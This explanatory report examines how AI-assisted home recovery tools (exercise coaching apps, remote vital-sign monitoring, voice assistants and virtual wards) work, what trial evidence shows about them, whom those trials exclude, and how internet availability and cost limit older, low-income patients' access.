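# The digital divide in home health technology: what keeps older adults from using AI recovery tools

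## What AI recovery tools do at home and what they require

AI recovery tools are programs that use machine learning to coach, monitor or advise patients recovering at home from an operation, a hospital stay or a serious illness. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The tools are a form of telehealth, which is health care provided at a distance by video, telephone, message or connected device. Some check a patient's exercises through a camera. Others send heart readings to a hospital or call the patient with questions about symptoms.

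Health services offer AI recovery tools partly because recovery care is scarce. In Singapore, the median wait for a place at a day rehabilitation centre is around 20 days (Tan, Seah and colleagues, 2026, *Implementation and Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Telerehabilitation System*). To benefit from one of these tools, a patient needs an internet or telephone connection, a suitable device, the ability to use it, and a health service that offers the tool and follows up the results. Older people on low incomes are the most likely to lack one or more of these, an inequality researchers call the digital divide.

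### From the camera to the clinician

A 78-year-old woman recovering at home from a knee replacement might use a tablet exercise app such as Rehabi, described in *Design and Development of Rehabi, a mHealth Telerehabilitation Platform* (González-Mendoza, Aguilar-Sierra and colleagues, 2026). She logs in and watches a looping video of the day's exercise, with the number of repetitions her clinician has prescribed. She then presses a button to start the camera, which needs a view of her whole body. In the developers' tests, an operator held the tablet about 1.5 metres above the floor and 2.5 metres from the patient, with even light and a plain background. At home she needs a tripod or somebody to hold the tablet.

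Pose-estimation software, a machine-learning program that locates parts of the body in a picture, marks her hip, knee, ankle and toe in each frame of the video. The rest is geometry. The app draws one arrow from hip to knee (u) and another from knee to ankle (v), and computes the angle between them:

θ = arccos( u·v / (|u| × |v|) )

Here u·v is the dot product, a measure of how much the two arrows point the same way, and |u| and |v| are their lengths. When the leg is straight, the thigh and shin point in the same direction and the angle is close to 0°. When the shin is at a right angle to the thigh, the dot product is zero and the angle is 90°. If the software fails to find the ankle for a few frames, the app fills the gap with a straight line between the last good position and the next, then filters out the jitter. The patient sees her own image with the joints and angles drawn on top.

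The app stores the angles and uploads them when there is a connection. Her clinician can see on a dashboard how much of the programme each patient has completed, and can change the exercises or the number of repetitions. Her treatment stays the same until the clinician finds time to look and changes it. Machine learning is used only to find the joints, and a formula produces the feedback.

Other coaching systems use motion sensors instead of a camera. In ATLAS, the programme that Tan and colleagues set up in three Singapore hospitals, patients borrowed a tablet and strapped on a small wireless sensor. A three-dimensional figure on the screen copied their movements, with visual and sound cues, and staff followed their progress through a web portal. The system also relied a good deal on staff, who visited each patient daily in hospital until the patient or a caregiver could work the device,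 gave out a telephone number for problems, and got in touch when a device went unused for three days in a row. The app ran only in English and Mandarin, although some older people in Singapore read only Malay or Tamil.

*Patients' experiences and usability of a self-directed m-health exercise intervention* (2025) examines re.flex, an app that uses two sensors, one above and one below the knee, and plays a spoken instruction when the patient does an exercise incorrectly. Some tools need no equipment beyond a phone. In *Smartphone-Based Gait Assessment Captures Functional Recovery Following Total Knee Arthroplasty*, Thai, Marrone and colleagues (2026) studied OneStep, an app that estimates stride length and walking speed from the phone's built-in sensors.

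A strap-on sensor is less affected by lighting and distance than a camera-based tool, but someone has to attach it, charge it and keep it connected. Chew, Scully and colleagues (2025) interviewed six knee-replacement patients in Singapore for *Understanding Patient and Physiotherapist Requirements for a Personalized Automated Smartphone Telemonitored App*. The patients wanted to avoid wearables for this reason, and they wanted someone to take them through the app in person before they used it alone. The sample was small, and all six patients could already use at least one smartphone app.

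The AI behind home coaching varies widely in sophistication. *Enhancing home rehabilitation through AI-driven virtual assistants* (Olawade, Adeleye and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that make exercises harder as the patient improves and notify a physiotherapist when progress stalls. However, *Application of artificial intelligence in postoperative orthopedic rehabilitation* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that most used AI to predict a risk, such as infection, a blood clot or a fall, while few used it to adjust the patient's care. *From One-Size-Fits-All to Data-Driven Recovery* (Pagano, Dendorfer and Renkawitz, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about commercial wearables. Machine learning can extract more information from a walking pattern than a step count provides, but there is little evidence yet for rehabilitation that adapts itself. The term "AI"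 is also used loosely, since Wang and colleagues count expert systems, which may only apply "if this, then that" rules written by people.

### Remote monitoring with automatic alerts

Remote monitoring is the regular collection of a patient's readings or symptoms at home for a care team to review. NHS England's guidance *Virtual wards enabled by technology* sets out the minimum requirements. The patient enters agreed measurements in an app or website, or a device sends them automatically. A clinical team reviews the data remotely on a dashboard and receives an alert when readings move outside agreed limits.

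*Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home* (Sigvardt, Mølgaard and colleagues, 2026) describes a Copenhagen project that followed adults who had gone home after an acute illness. A chest patch recorded heart rate and breathing, a wrist device measured blood oxygen, and a cuff took blood pressure every hour. All three sent their readings by Bluetooth to a tablet, which passed them over the 4G mobile network to a hospital server. The patients had to put the devices back on after washing and change the batteries after two days. Staff contacted or visited them daily to check the devices' placement and signal.

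It is difficult to decide which readings need attention. A slipped sensor or a climb up the stairs can produce an alarming number, and staff who receive too many false alarms stop responding to real ones. The Copenhagen team therefore used rules that combine the size of a deviation with its duration. Blood oxygen at or below 92% triggered an alert only after an hour. The delay was ten minutes at 88%, five minutes at 85%, and one minute at 80%. These rules are clever, but they are simple enough for clinicians to write on paper and don't use machine learning.

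Simmons, Walshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Remote monitoring virtual wards for surgical patients*, reviewed 55 studies of monitoring before or after surgery. Twenty used automatic alerts triggered by a threshold, and in 15 staff read through the submitted data. Only four measured the time from an alert to a clinical review, so the last step, when someone acts, is the least documented. Learned models play a minor part in this work. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Home-Care and Community Nursing* (2026), a review, lists programs that predict risk and software that assesses wounds from photographs that patients send in.

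How much work older patients must do themselves may matter more than how sophisticated the alerts are. *Remote Vital Sign Monitoring in Acutely Unwell Hospital at Home Patients* (Greer, Roman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active monitoring, in which the patient or a caregiver takes and reports the readings, from passive monitoring, in which a wearable device records and sends them automatically. The Oxford system it describes used both. A chest patch worked without any action from patients, but they had to put on an oxygen sensor at intervals and write their blood pressure and temperature in a paper diary. The tablet used the mobile network, so patients needed a mobile signal at home but not wireline broadband (high-speed internet by cable, fibre or telephone line).

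### Conversational assistants

A conversational assistant asks patients questions or answers theirs, in speech or text. A voice assistant is one that people speak to and that answers aloud. Dora, a British voice assistant, telephones patients about three to four weeks after routine cataract surgery. It needs no app and works on a landline. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (Sevgi, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes the call. The program asks a fixed set of questions about redness, pain, vision, flashing lights and floaters, and a fixed rule sorts the answers into "pass" or "fail". A clinician reads the report and decides what happens next.

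That version uses machine learning mainly to recognise speech. For a trial in ten languages, the developers plan to use a large language model for the conversation and keep the fixed sorting rule and the clinician's review. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text that composes its own replies. Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar (2025), in *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine*, call these newer systems "generative AI voice agents". They let patients ask their own questions in their own words, but the language model can give a fluent answer that is false.

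One common precaution is retrieval-augmented generation. The program searches a library of approved material for relevant passages, and the language model writes an answer from them. AIVA, the chatbot in *The Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Model* (2025), works this way, using medically verified instructions for recovery after surgery. An assistant that only answers questions cannot alert a clinician unless the health service builds a way to do so. If the woman with the new knee types that her calf is hot and swollen, which can mean a blood clot, a correct answer helps her only if she acts on it or someone else learns of her symptoms.

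### Virtual wards

A virtual ward provides hospital-level care at home, including remote monitoring. NHS England's *Virtual wards operational framework* requires a named senior clinician accountable for every patient, a daily review by a team, staff on duty from 8am to 8pm every day with cover at night, and access to blood tests, scans and home visits. Stays should last no more than 14 days. Remote monitoring alone does not qualify as a virtual ward. A patient recovering normally from a knee replacement would not be admitted to one, but she might be if she caught a chest infection that would otherwise put her in hospital.

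Not all writers use that definition. Simmons and colleagues include any programme in which surgical patients regularly submit data from home, and many of those would not meet the English standard. A favourable finding about "virtual wards" may therefore be about care from a doctor at the bedside or about an app with a questionnaire.

Remote monitoring at home does not require AI. The Oxford service that Greer and colleagues studied sends staff to the home daily during the acute phase, and its monitoring system had no automatic alerts. Instead, the team looked at the data each day, and patients telephoned if they felt worse. Even with staff this closely involved, roles and responsibilities for remote monitoring can be unclear, as health workers complained in the interview study *Why is implementing remote monitoring in virtual wards (Hospital at Home)* (2025).

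Much of the evidence on home recovery concerns ordinary telehealth: video calls, questionnaires, thresholds and visits. It is still relevant to AI tools, because a patient without a connection or a working device cannot use either. But it does not show whether the machine-learning component adds anything, which trials would need to test.

### What each kind of tool requires

| Requirement | Exercise coaching | Remote monitoring with alerts | Conversational assistant | Virtual ward |
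|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Internet to send results; some apps can wait and upload later | Steady Wi-Fi or mobile signal | Telephone line for a call; internet for a chatbot | Telephone, plus internet or mobile signal for monitoring |
| Device | Phone or tablet, sometimes with a strap-on sensor | Phone or tablet with a cuff, oxygen sensor or patch | Any telephone for a call; phone, tablet or computer for a chatbot | Monitoring kit, often on loan; staff bring other equipment |
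| Space | Room to exercise; for a camera, about 2.5 metres and even light | A place to keep and charge devices | Somewhere quiet and private | A home where staff can treat the patient safely |
| Skills | Log in, start the exercise, place the camera or sensor | Take readings on time, enter them, change batteries | Understand the language and describe symptoms | Know when and how to call for help; take some readings |
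| Senses and movement | See the screen or hear the cues; do the exercise safely | Read a display; fit a cuff or finger clip | Hear and speak, or read and type | Fewer demands where staff take the readings |
| Helper | Often useful, to hold the device or guard against a fall | Useful for patches, cuffs and batteries | Useful if hearing, memory or language is a problem | Often a family carer, alongside visiting staff |
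| Responsible clinician | Therapist who reads the results and changes the plan | Team that answers alerts, with a plan for nights | Clinician who reads the report and calls back | Named senior clinician, with a daily team review |

A patient needs every item in a column, or a substitute for it. The health service decides who provides the substitute. A hospital can lend a tablet with mobile data, send a nurse to take the reading, or telephone the patient instead. NHS England's *A guide to setting up technology-enabled virtual wards* tells services to have alternatives ready for patients who cannot use the technology or do not want to. Where no alternative exists, the result is digital exclusion: being unable to use a digital service for lack of a connection, a device, money, skill or an accessible design.

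### The digital divide and health inequity

The digital divide has three levels, and any one of them can fail on its own. *Access* is whether a person has the connection and the device. *Use* is whether the person can operate them for the task. A woman who video-calls her grandchildren every week may still be unable to prop up a tablet so that the camera takes in her whole leg. *Benefit* is whether using the tool helps. She may complete every exercise and gain little because the software misjudges her movements or no physiotherapist opens the dashboard. Broadband subscription counts measure only access, and log-in counts measure use but not benefit.

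A health inequity is an avoidable and unfair difference in health between social groups. For example, it is an inequity if patients in poor districts regain less movement because rehabilitation has moved to an app that they cannot run. Slower healing in a patient whose arthritis was worse is not in itself an inequity. The digital divide does not automatically cause inequities, because patients lose nothing by lacking an ineffective app if they can still get clinic appointments. The risk is greater when a tool works well but reaches mainly the better-off, or when a service withdraws the older form of care to pay for the new one.

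Studies of these gaps often report an odds ratio, which is one group's odds of doing something divided by another group's odds. A group's odds are the number of people who do it divided by the number who do not. If 20 of 100 poorer patients and 50 of 100 richer patients use a tool, their odds are 20/80 (0.25) and 50/50 (1), so the odds ratio is 0.25. A ratio of 1 means no difference. When the outcome is common, an odds ratio makes the gap look larger than a comparison of proportions does. In this example, the poorer patients are 40% as likely as the richer patients to use the tool, even though the odds ratio is 0.25.

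## What the trials show and whom they leave out

In trials of home exercise, patients who followed a supervised digital programme often recovered about as well as patients who saw a therapist in person. There is much less evidence that machine learning adds any benefit. Little is also known about how older patients on low incomes would fare, because researchers often recruited only people who could already use the technology and seldom recorded income or education.

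### Arm recovery after a stroke

Abdalla, El Arab and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in rehabilitation*, examined 32 reviews from a search that ended in September 2025. They found the most consistent benefit in people relearning to use an arm after a stroke. Patients who trained with a robot, with or without virtual reality, became better at reaching, grasping and handling objects than patients who had conventional therapy. But they did not reliably regain more of the arm's underlying movement or become more independent in daily life.

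Reviews of this kind often express a benefit as a standardised mean difference, which lets researchers combine trials that used different scales:

standardised mean difference = (average score with the tool − average score without it) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely patients' scores vary. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Abdalla and colleagues give two very different figures for the arm, though both favour the technology. Their summary table puts the gain from robots at a trivial 0.14, with a 95% interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) of 0.02 to 0.26. Their discussion cites large gains of about 0.7 to 0.9 on a test of gripping and lifting, from an analysis of 101 trials with 4,702 participants.

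Much of the benefit may have nothing to do with AI. A robot, for example, can guide an arm along a fixed path without machine learning. Only eight of the 32 reviews dealt specifically with working machine-learning systems. Four covered devices without machine learning, nineteen covered both, and one discussed only AI's potential.

Extra practice could also explain the gains. Patients with a robot or a game often did more repetitions than the comparison group. Their advantage tended to shrink when researchers gave both groups the same amount of exercise and used scorers who didn't know which group each patient was in. Researchers also measured practice unevenly, because devices logged every session in the technology group while comparison patients relied on memory or paper diaries. If practice produces the gains, patients without the tool could get the same benefit by doing more of another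 kind of exercise.

Machine-learning systems also tend to perform worse in use than in the laboratory. In one comparison, programs that read a patient's intended movement from brain signals were about 98.8% accurate on recorded data but only about 50% accurate in live use. Programs that grade exercises from video are less accurate on people who were not in the training data.

For other conditions, Abdalla and colleagues judged the effects modest or uncertain. They also found that patients had adverse events, mostly mild, in about 0.3% of 84,534 sessions of telerehabilitation (rehabilitation delivered at a distance). However, researchers rarely recorded problems at home systematically, so the true rate may be higher.

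### Back pain and knee replacement

Two network meta-analyses from 2026 give more detail. A meta-analysis pools the results of several trials, and a network meta-analysis also estimates differences between treatments that no trial compared directly. For example, if an app improves a score by 5 points over usual care and a robot improves it by 8, the robot should improve it by about 3 points more than the app. This estimate holds only if the patients and the usual care were similar in both sets of trials.

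*Comparative Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Telerehabilitation, Telerehabilitation, In-Person Care, and Usual Care* (Gu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) pooled 20 trials with 1,854 participants who had chronic low back pain without a specific cause. At 12 weeks, remote exercise reduced pain much more than usual care, defined as basic education and general exercise advice (standardised mean difference 1.23, 95% interval 0.89 to 1.55). There was no clear difference between remote and in-person exercise (0.13, −0.26 to 0.53).

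The effect on disability was less consistent. At eight weeks, remote exercise improved scores on the Oswestry index, a 100-point disability scale, by an average of 4.1 points more than usual care did. The team estimated that the true effect in a new but comparable setting could range from 1.4 points worse to 9.7 points better.

These results are mostly for apps with instruction videos and for video calls. Gu and colleagues analysed AI-assisted programmes separately, and their evidence on pain came mainly from one trial with 34 participants. For four weeks, 18 exercised with AI guidance and 16 followed a video of the same exercises. The direct estimate favoured AI by 0.99, but the interval ran from −0.49 to 2.4, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate disadvantage to a very large benefit. The team concluded that clinicians should not base decisions on the AI results until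 larger trials are done.

*Effectiveness of Digital Health Interventions on Rehabilitation Outcomes in Patients* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 trials of rehabilitation after knee replacement, with 3,067 participants. The programmes lasted from a few days to six months, and the average age in most trials was in the sixties, much closer to that of the patients who need recovery care. Patients who used a mobile app could bend the knee 6.4° further than patients in conventional rehabilitation (95% interval 2.8° to 9.9°). With a robot, the gain was 9.0° (5.9° to 12.1°). The researchers took 9° as the smallest improvement that matters to patients, so the average gain from an app was too small to meet that threshold. App users also reported 0.66 points less pain on a 10-point scale, but the interval included zero.

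One category in this analysis covers systems that combine sensors, cameras or a web platform with remote monitoring and feedback. These are close to the AI coaching tools described earlier. Patients who used them scored 6.9 points higher on a knee-function scale than patients in conventional rehabilitation, a difference large enough to matter to them, but showed no clear gain in knee bending and reported about one point more pain. Zhang and colleagues rated the certainty of most comparisons as low or very low.

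The amount of exercise also matters. In most of the knee trials, researchers compared conventional rehabilitation plus a digital programme with conventional rehabilitation alone. Patients in the digital group bent the knee 5.4° further in trials where they received more treatment in total, but most effects were small or close to zero in trials where both groups received the same amount.

### What "non-inferior" means

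A tool that works about as well as a therapist can help patients who would otherwise wait or travel a long way. To test whether a tool works that well, researchers run a non-inferiority trial, which determines whether a new treatment is worse than the established one by more than an acceptable amount, called the margin. They must set the margin in advance.

*AI-Enabled Telerehabilitation for Chronic Nonspecific Neck Pain* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, which randomly assigned 116 people with neck pain at two Beijing hospitals to exercise at home or in an outpatient clinic. Both groups followed the same programme of about 30 minutes, three times a week, for 24 weeks. The home group wore a motion sensor linked to a smartphone app, which recognised their movements and used fixed thresholds to point out errors. A physical therapist reviewed the data and decided on any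 changes.

The main outcome was a disability score from 0 to 100, on which lower is better. The team set the margin at 10 points, the low end of the range that earlier studies had found meaningful to patients. The test was therefore:

upper end of the 95% interval for (home score − clinic score) < 10

After 24 weeks the average score had fallen from 41.2 to 18.3 in the home group and from 40.9 to 20.8 in the clinic group. The difference was −2.5, with an interval of −6.2 to 1.2. At the least favourable end of that interval, the home group was only 1.2 points behind, so the programme would have passed even with a much stricter margin.

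This is a stronger result than "no significant difference". If the interval had been −6 to 12, the two groups would not have differed significantly, but the home programme might have been 12 points worse, and the trial would have failed to show non-inferiority. Small trials often find no significant difference simply because their intervals are wide. Abdalla and colleagues therefore did not accept claims of non-inferiority from researchers who had set no margin in advance.

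The neck trial is good evidence that supervised exercise can move from a clinic to the home. It does not show what the AI contributed, because no third group did the same exercises at home with the same therapist but without the sensor. There was also no untreated group, so some of the improvement of 20 points or more may have been natural recovery. The patients knew which group they were in and rated their own disability. One author works for the company that makes the system. The team registered the trial after enrolment had begun, but reports that the protocol did not change.

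The participants' age is a bigger problem for anyone planning care for older people. Zhao and colleagues admitted only people aged 18 to 60 who could use a smartphone and were willing to use the system. The average age was about 40. A 78-year-old recovering from a knee replacement could not have joined, even if she was comfortable using her phone.

An American trial called VERITAS compared usual physiotherapy after a knee replacement with a virtual exercise assistant that tracked patients' movements at home. The participants were about 65 on average and were treated for 12 weeks. The virtual programme was non-inferior on knee function, and rehabilitation cost about $2,745 less per patient. The virtual group also had fewer hospital readmissions, 12 against 30. *Digital Telerehabilitation After Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Reddy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies, including VERITAS,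 which mostly found that function recovered about as well with digital rehabilitation as with conventional care.

Zhang and colleagues report fall rates of 19.4% in the virtual group and 14.6% with usual care. The trial did not prove that the virtual programme causes falls, but it could not rule out an unacceptable increase. For a frail patient who lives alone, the possible added risk of falling may matter more than a few degrees of knee movement.

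### A large effect in older adults

One pooled analysis, *Comparing the Effects of AI-Assisted and Traditional Exercise on Physical Health Outcomes* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025), appears to offer the missing evidence. It included only trials of people aged 60 or over and reports that AI-assisted exercise improved walking more than conventional rehabilitation did, with a standardised mean difference of 1.33, a very large effect.

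The paper's abstract gives 70 randomised trials with 808 participants, but its description of study selection ends with 20 trials and the same number of participants. The 808 participants would average fewer than 12 per trial across 70 trials, or about 40 across 20. The total of 20 is more plausible because the walking analysis alone has 18 trials and 567 participants, an average of 31 or 32 per trial. The discussion and conclusion nevertheless repeat the figure of 70.

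The results also contain errors. For balance, the paper gives an effect of 0.76 with an interval of 0.63 to 2.16. An interval for this kind of estimate should be roughly symmetrical around the estimate, but the midpoint of this one is about 1.4, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. The abstract describes the variation between trials as low, with at most 38.5% of it due to real differences rather than chance, but the figure for walking is 63.5%.

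The participants were also younger than "older adults" might suggest, with an average age of about 63.6. If everyone was at least 60, at most 24% could have been 75 or over, and the share would be that high only if everyone else was exactly 60. The analysis therefore provides little evidence about people in their late seventies and eighties.

Even taken at face value, the results do not show that the benefit comes from AI. Software without real-time AI improved walking by 1.08, which was not statistically different from the 1.33 for software with it. Software without AI also did slightly better on quality of life. Fan and colleagues' paper is weak evidence for digital exercise in people in their early sixties, and it should not outweigh the more cautious findings on back pain and knee replacement.

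### Who could join

Researchers often required participants to have access to technology. Simmons and colleagues counted the entry rules in their review of 55 studies of remote monitoring, which included 27,093 surgical patients.

| Entry rule | Studies (of 55) |
|---|---|
| Patient must speak the local language | 22 |
| Patient must have a smartphone or other specific device | 21 |
| Patient must have digital skills | 7 |
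| Patient must have internet or Wi-Fi | 6 |
| No severe additional illness or high medical risk | 6 |
| No cognitive or sensory impairment | 5 |
| Patient must have a caregiver | 3 |
| Patient must not be elderly | 1 |

Of the studies, 40% had a language requirement, 38% required a device and 11% required internet access. These percentages do not show how many people the researchers turned away, because a small pilot counts as much as a study of thousands.

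Barriers were probably more common than the table suggests. Patients used a smartphone app in 36 studies, but only 21 listed a phone or other device as a requirement. Some of the other teams may have lent phones, and some may have required a device without reporting it. Only three studies used text messages or ordinary telephone calls as the main technology.

Some of these rules are easier to defend than others. A patient with dementia may be unsafe if no one can help her respond to a warning. Simmons and colleagues accept that rules about cognition or caregivers may be clinically appropriate, but they see the phone, internet and language requirements as barriers that services might be able to remove.

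Patients in these studies were generally satisfied and found the systems usable, but the findings leave out the views of people who had no phone or could not read the questions. The studies are also weak evidence of clinical benefit. Only seven were randomised trials, 50 each took place at a single centre, and 28 were pilot or feasibility studies.

Knee-replacement trials had similar entry requirements. According to Reddy and colleagues, several required a smartphone, internet access or an email address, and some admitted only people already competent with technology. Even with the equipment, 60% of participants in one small study of a digital home programme needed a caregiver's help to use the motion trackers or the app. Patients who live alone might have done much worse.

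It is harder to tell whether the trials left out poorer people, because researchers rarely collected the information. *How equitable is digital rehabilitation for people after stroke?* (Stockley, Hirst and colleagues, 2025) took a random sample of trials published from 2011 to 2021 and checked 87 of them, with 4,271 participants, against a list called PROGRESS-Plus. PROGRESS stands for place of residence, race or ethnicity (with culture and language), occupation, gender or sex, religion, education, socioeconomic status and social capital (support from family, friends and community). "Plus" adds age, disability, features of relationships, and circumstances that change with time, such as time since the stroke.

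The team looked for each of these 12 factors in three places: the rules for who could join, the rules for who could not, and the description of participants at the start. Out of a possible 36 points, the average score was 7.05 and the highest was 14. Researchers described participants' age in 92% of the trials and their gender in 88.5%, but reported education, social capital or socioeconomic status in fewer than 5%. In the detailed results, researchers reported socioeconomic status in none of the trials.

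Few of the stroke researchers explicitly excluded people because of income or education. They may have done so unintentionally, for example because poorer patients could not travel to the research centre, but readers cannot tell without a record of who took part. By contrast, 78% of the trials had explicit exclusion rules related to disability, including rules about mental illness or the capacity to consent. This matters a great deal in stroke research because about 40% of people who have had a stroke may have significant cognitive problems and about 20% have difficulty communicating.

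The sample is a limited guide to home tools because most of the trials tested robots, electrical or magnetic stimulation, or virtual reality. Only one tested telehealth, and none tested an app. The telehealth trial scored 12, well above average, and newer trials scored slightly higher than older ones. Researchers studying today's apps may therefore keep better records, although one trial is too few to show this.

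### Why the effect in excluded patients is unknown

Random assignment makes the groups within a trial comparable. It does not make them resemble the patients who never entered. If *p* is the share of all patients who could join a trial, the average effect of offering the tool to everyone is:

average effect = *p* × (effect in patients who could join) + (1 − *p*) × (effect in patients who could not)

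A trial estimates the effect only in patients who could join. Suppose 60% of patients could join, and the tool improves their recovery scores by 6 points. If the other 40% would gain 2 points, the average gain across all patients is 4.4 points. If they would gain 10, it is 7.6. If they cannot use the tool and gain nothing, it is 3.6. The trial result would be the same in all three cases. Similarly, good results among older adults already enrolled in digital programmes do not show how much other older adults would benefit.

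The effect may well be smaller in excluded patients. Someone who struggles with the app will probably do fewer exercises, and practice seems to account for much of the benefit. A patient with several illnesses may have to stop often or be unable to do the exercises safely. A loose sensor can end the session for someone who has no helper. The falls in VERITAS also suggest that harm could be more common among frailer people.

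But the effect could also be larger, because it depends on what care the patient would otherwise receive. In the back-pain analysis by Gu and colleagues, remote exercise had a large advantage over general advice and almost none over in-person exercise. An app might therefore do little for a well-insured patient who lives near a clinic but could do a lot for a poorer patient who would otherwise go home with a leaflet, provided she had the equipment and support to use it. The poorer patient may also have more room to improve. As Stockley and colleagues point out, people of lower socioeconomic status are more likely to have a stroke and tend to recover less well afterwards.

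Recruiting a wider range of patients would only partly solve the problem, because researchers would also have to report results for each group. Abdalla and colleagues found that none of the systematic reviews they examined gave effects by sex, race or socioeconomic status. Such comparisons need large trials. If half of a trial's participants are poor and half are not, the margin of error for the difference in effect between the two groups is about twice that for the overall effect. In the neck-pain trial, the overall margin was about 3.7 points either way, so the margin for such a comparison would have been about 7.4. Reducing it to 3.7 would have required roughly four times as many participants.

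### A trial that lends the equipment

The ATLAS trial in Singapore avoids some of these filters. Tan and colleagues recruited 407 patients between January and September 2025 from three community hospitals, where people stay for several weeks of rehabilitation before going home. The patients were recovering from a hip fracture, had a muscle or joint condition (including knee replacement), or had become weak through illness and inactivity. People aged 21 to 99 were eligible.

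Participants did not need their own device. Those assigned to the AI-assisted programme received free equipment, training and telephone support, as described earlier. They used the equipment for 12 weeks in total, first in hospital and then at home, where staff collected it at the end. Teaching patients on the ward lets them make mistakes while someone is nearby to help.

Patients still had to understand English or Mandarin and be "suitable and able" to do the exercises. The team excluded people whose cognitive or psychiatric condition affected their ability to follow instructions, people who carried drug-resistant bacteria, and people who could not put their full weight on their legs or had restrictions on how far they could move a joint. The last rule would exclude some patients with hip fractures, who are among those with the most to regain.

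The comparison group receives usual care, including therapy in hospital, referral to outpatient rehabilitation and exercises explained in person or on paper. The AI group receives the same care plus the programme. The main outcome is the modified Barthel index, a 100-point measure of how independently a person can wash, dress, walk and manage other daily tasks. The team will also compare quality of life, length of stay, readmissions within 30 days and cost, including staff time for teaching patients to use the device.

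The design will show whether the whole package helps, which is what a hospital needs to know before buying it. It will not separate the AI's effect from that of the extra exercise and attention that come with it, a problem shared by many of the knee trials. Tan and colleagues expected to submit the results for publication in the last quarter of 2026.

If the package works, a health service that wants the same results will have to supply the training and support as well as the tablet. It will also have to consider internet access, because the tablet needs it to send data and the description of what participants receive does not include it.

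## Home internet: availability, cost and quality

A hospital can lend a patient a tablet, but the tablet still has to send its data from her home. There may be no internet service at her address, or none she can afford. If she has a connection, it may be too slow or unreliable for the tool, or its data cap may be too low. A poor connection matters more for some tools than for others, because some use thousands of times more data.

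### How much data the tools use

Internet companies quote speeds in megabits per second (Mbps) and data allowances in gigabytes. There are eight bits in a byte, so a 30-minute video session with a therapist at 2 Mbps uses:

2 megabits per second × 1,800 seconds ÷ 8 = 450 megabytes

Twelve sessions a month use 5.4 gigabytes for video in one direction, or 10.8 gigabytes if the patient's tablet also sends video of the same quality.

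Remote monitoring uses far less data than video sessions. A device that sends a one-kilobyte reading every minute uses about 1.4 megabytes a day, or 43 megabytes in 30 days. It would take 312 days to use as much data as one video session.

An exercise app that uses the tablet to locate the patient's joints can also work with very little bandwidth, because it sends joint angles instead of pictures. If it records 30 angles a second at four bytes each, half an hour of exercise produces about 0.2 megabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of the data in the video session.

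| Tool | Data use under these assumptions | On a slow connection | During an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant that calls a landline | None | Works | Works, unless the landline runs over the internet |
| Text chatbot | 0.2 megabytes for 100 messages of 2 kilobytes | Works | Stops |
| Exercise app that measures joints on the device | 0.2 megabytes a session | Works | Works, but the therapist sees the results later |
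| Remote monitoring | 1.4 megabytes a day | Works | Alerts arrive late |
| Video session | 450 megabytes in each direction | Freezes or blurs below 2 Mbps | Stops |

Monitoring needs a steady connection but little speed. If the patient's connection fails for an hour, even the Copenhagen team's one-minute alert for very low blood oxygen may reach the hospital an hour late. The same outage would not harm an exercise app that stores its results.

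### No service at the address

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the federal broadband standard at 100 Mbps for downloads and 20 Mbps for uploads. The FCC (2026) reported that 96.9% of Americans could get fixed, ground-based service at that speed in June 2025, which leaves roughly 10 million people without it. The figure was 94.5% two years earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Pleased With Pace of Broadband Deployments* (2026). Telecompetitor's *Fiber access grew in the last half of 2025* cites an estimate that more than 1.1 million locations will still have no service after companies build everything that federal construction grants pay for.

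A patient at one of these addresses may be able to pay for a connection and know how to use one, but still have no way to send her results to her therapist's dashboard. An exercise app could still coach her.

The federal standard's upload speed of 20 Mbps is ten times what the video session above requires, so some homes that fall short of the standard could still run every tool in the table. But some homes counted as meeting the standard may not get that speed, because the FCC relies on coverage data from the internet companies. *The 2026 FCC Broadband Report* (2026), a post on the industry blog POTs and PANs, argues that some companies report exactly 100/20 Mbps and deliver less, and that mobile companies exaggerate their coverage outside cities. The post draws on long industry experience but gives no measurements.

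According to the FCC, 100/20 service is available almost everywhere in rural America once satellite is included. FCC commissioner Anna Gomez (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez*, called a similar claim about the whole population misleading and pointed out that fewer than half of satellite users experienced those speeds in 2025. Trees and buildings can block satellite signals, and in crowded areas providers have charged new customers a one-time fee of up to $1,500.

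Typical satellite upload speeds are 10 to 30 Mbps, which is ample for a 2 Mbps video session. For an older patient on a low income, the fee and the need for a clear view of the sky are probably bigger obstacles than speed. Gomez also worries about delay. She cites a target of 30 milliseconds for new AI applications from Nokia, which sells network equipment. Satellite users in remote places such as Alaska typically have delays of more than 100 milliseconds. A tool that analyses movement on the tablet, or sends a reading once a minute, would work equally well with either delay.

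### Service the household cannot afford

Most people without home broadband live where they could buy it. In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,511 adults, 78% said they subscribed to broadband at home. About 22% therefore do not, while 3.1% cannot get fixed service at the federal standard, so lack of service can explain at most about one in seven of those without a subscription. The rest may go without because of cost, lack of skill or lack of interest. The FCC's report does not help to separate these reasons because it leaves out affordability, an omission Gomez objected to.

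Cost plausibly keeps many older adults from having home internet. The National Digital Inclusion Alliance, which campaigns for wider internet access, gives a median price of $101 a month, or $1,212 a year, for 100/20 Mbps service in its summary of the FCC's 2024 report. At 2Life Communities, a housing charity near Boston, residents have an average income of $14,000, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Older Adults Technology Gap Persists Despite Gains* (2026). The median price would be almost 9% of that income, but only 1.2% of an income of $100,000. These residents could run most recovery tools on a slower plan if they found one that was cheaper. The FCC says prices for the most popular fixed services have fallen 6% in the past year, but a cut of that size would take only about $6 off a $101 bill.

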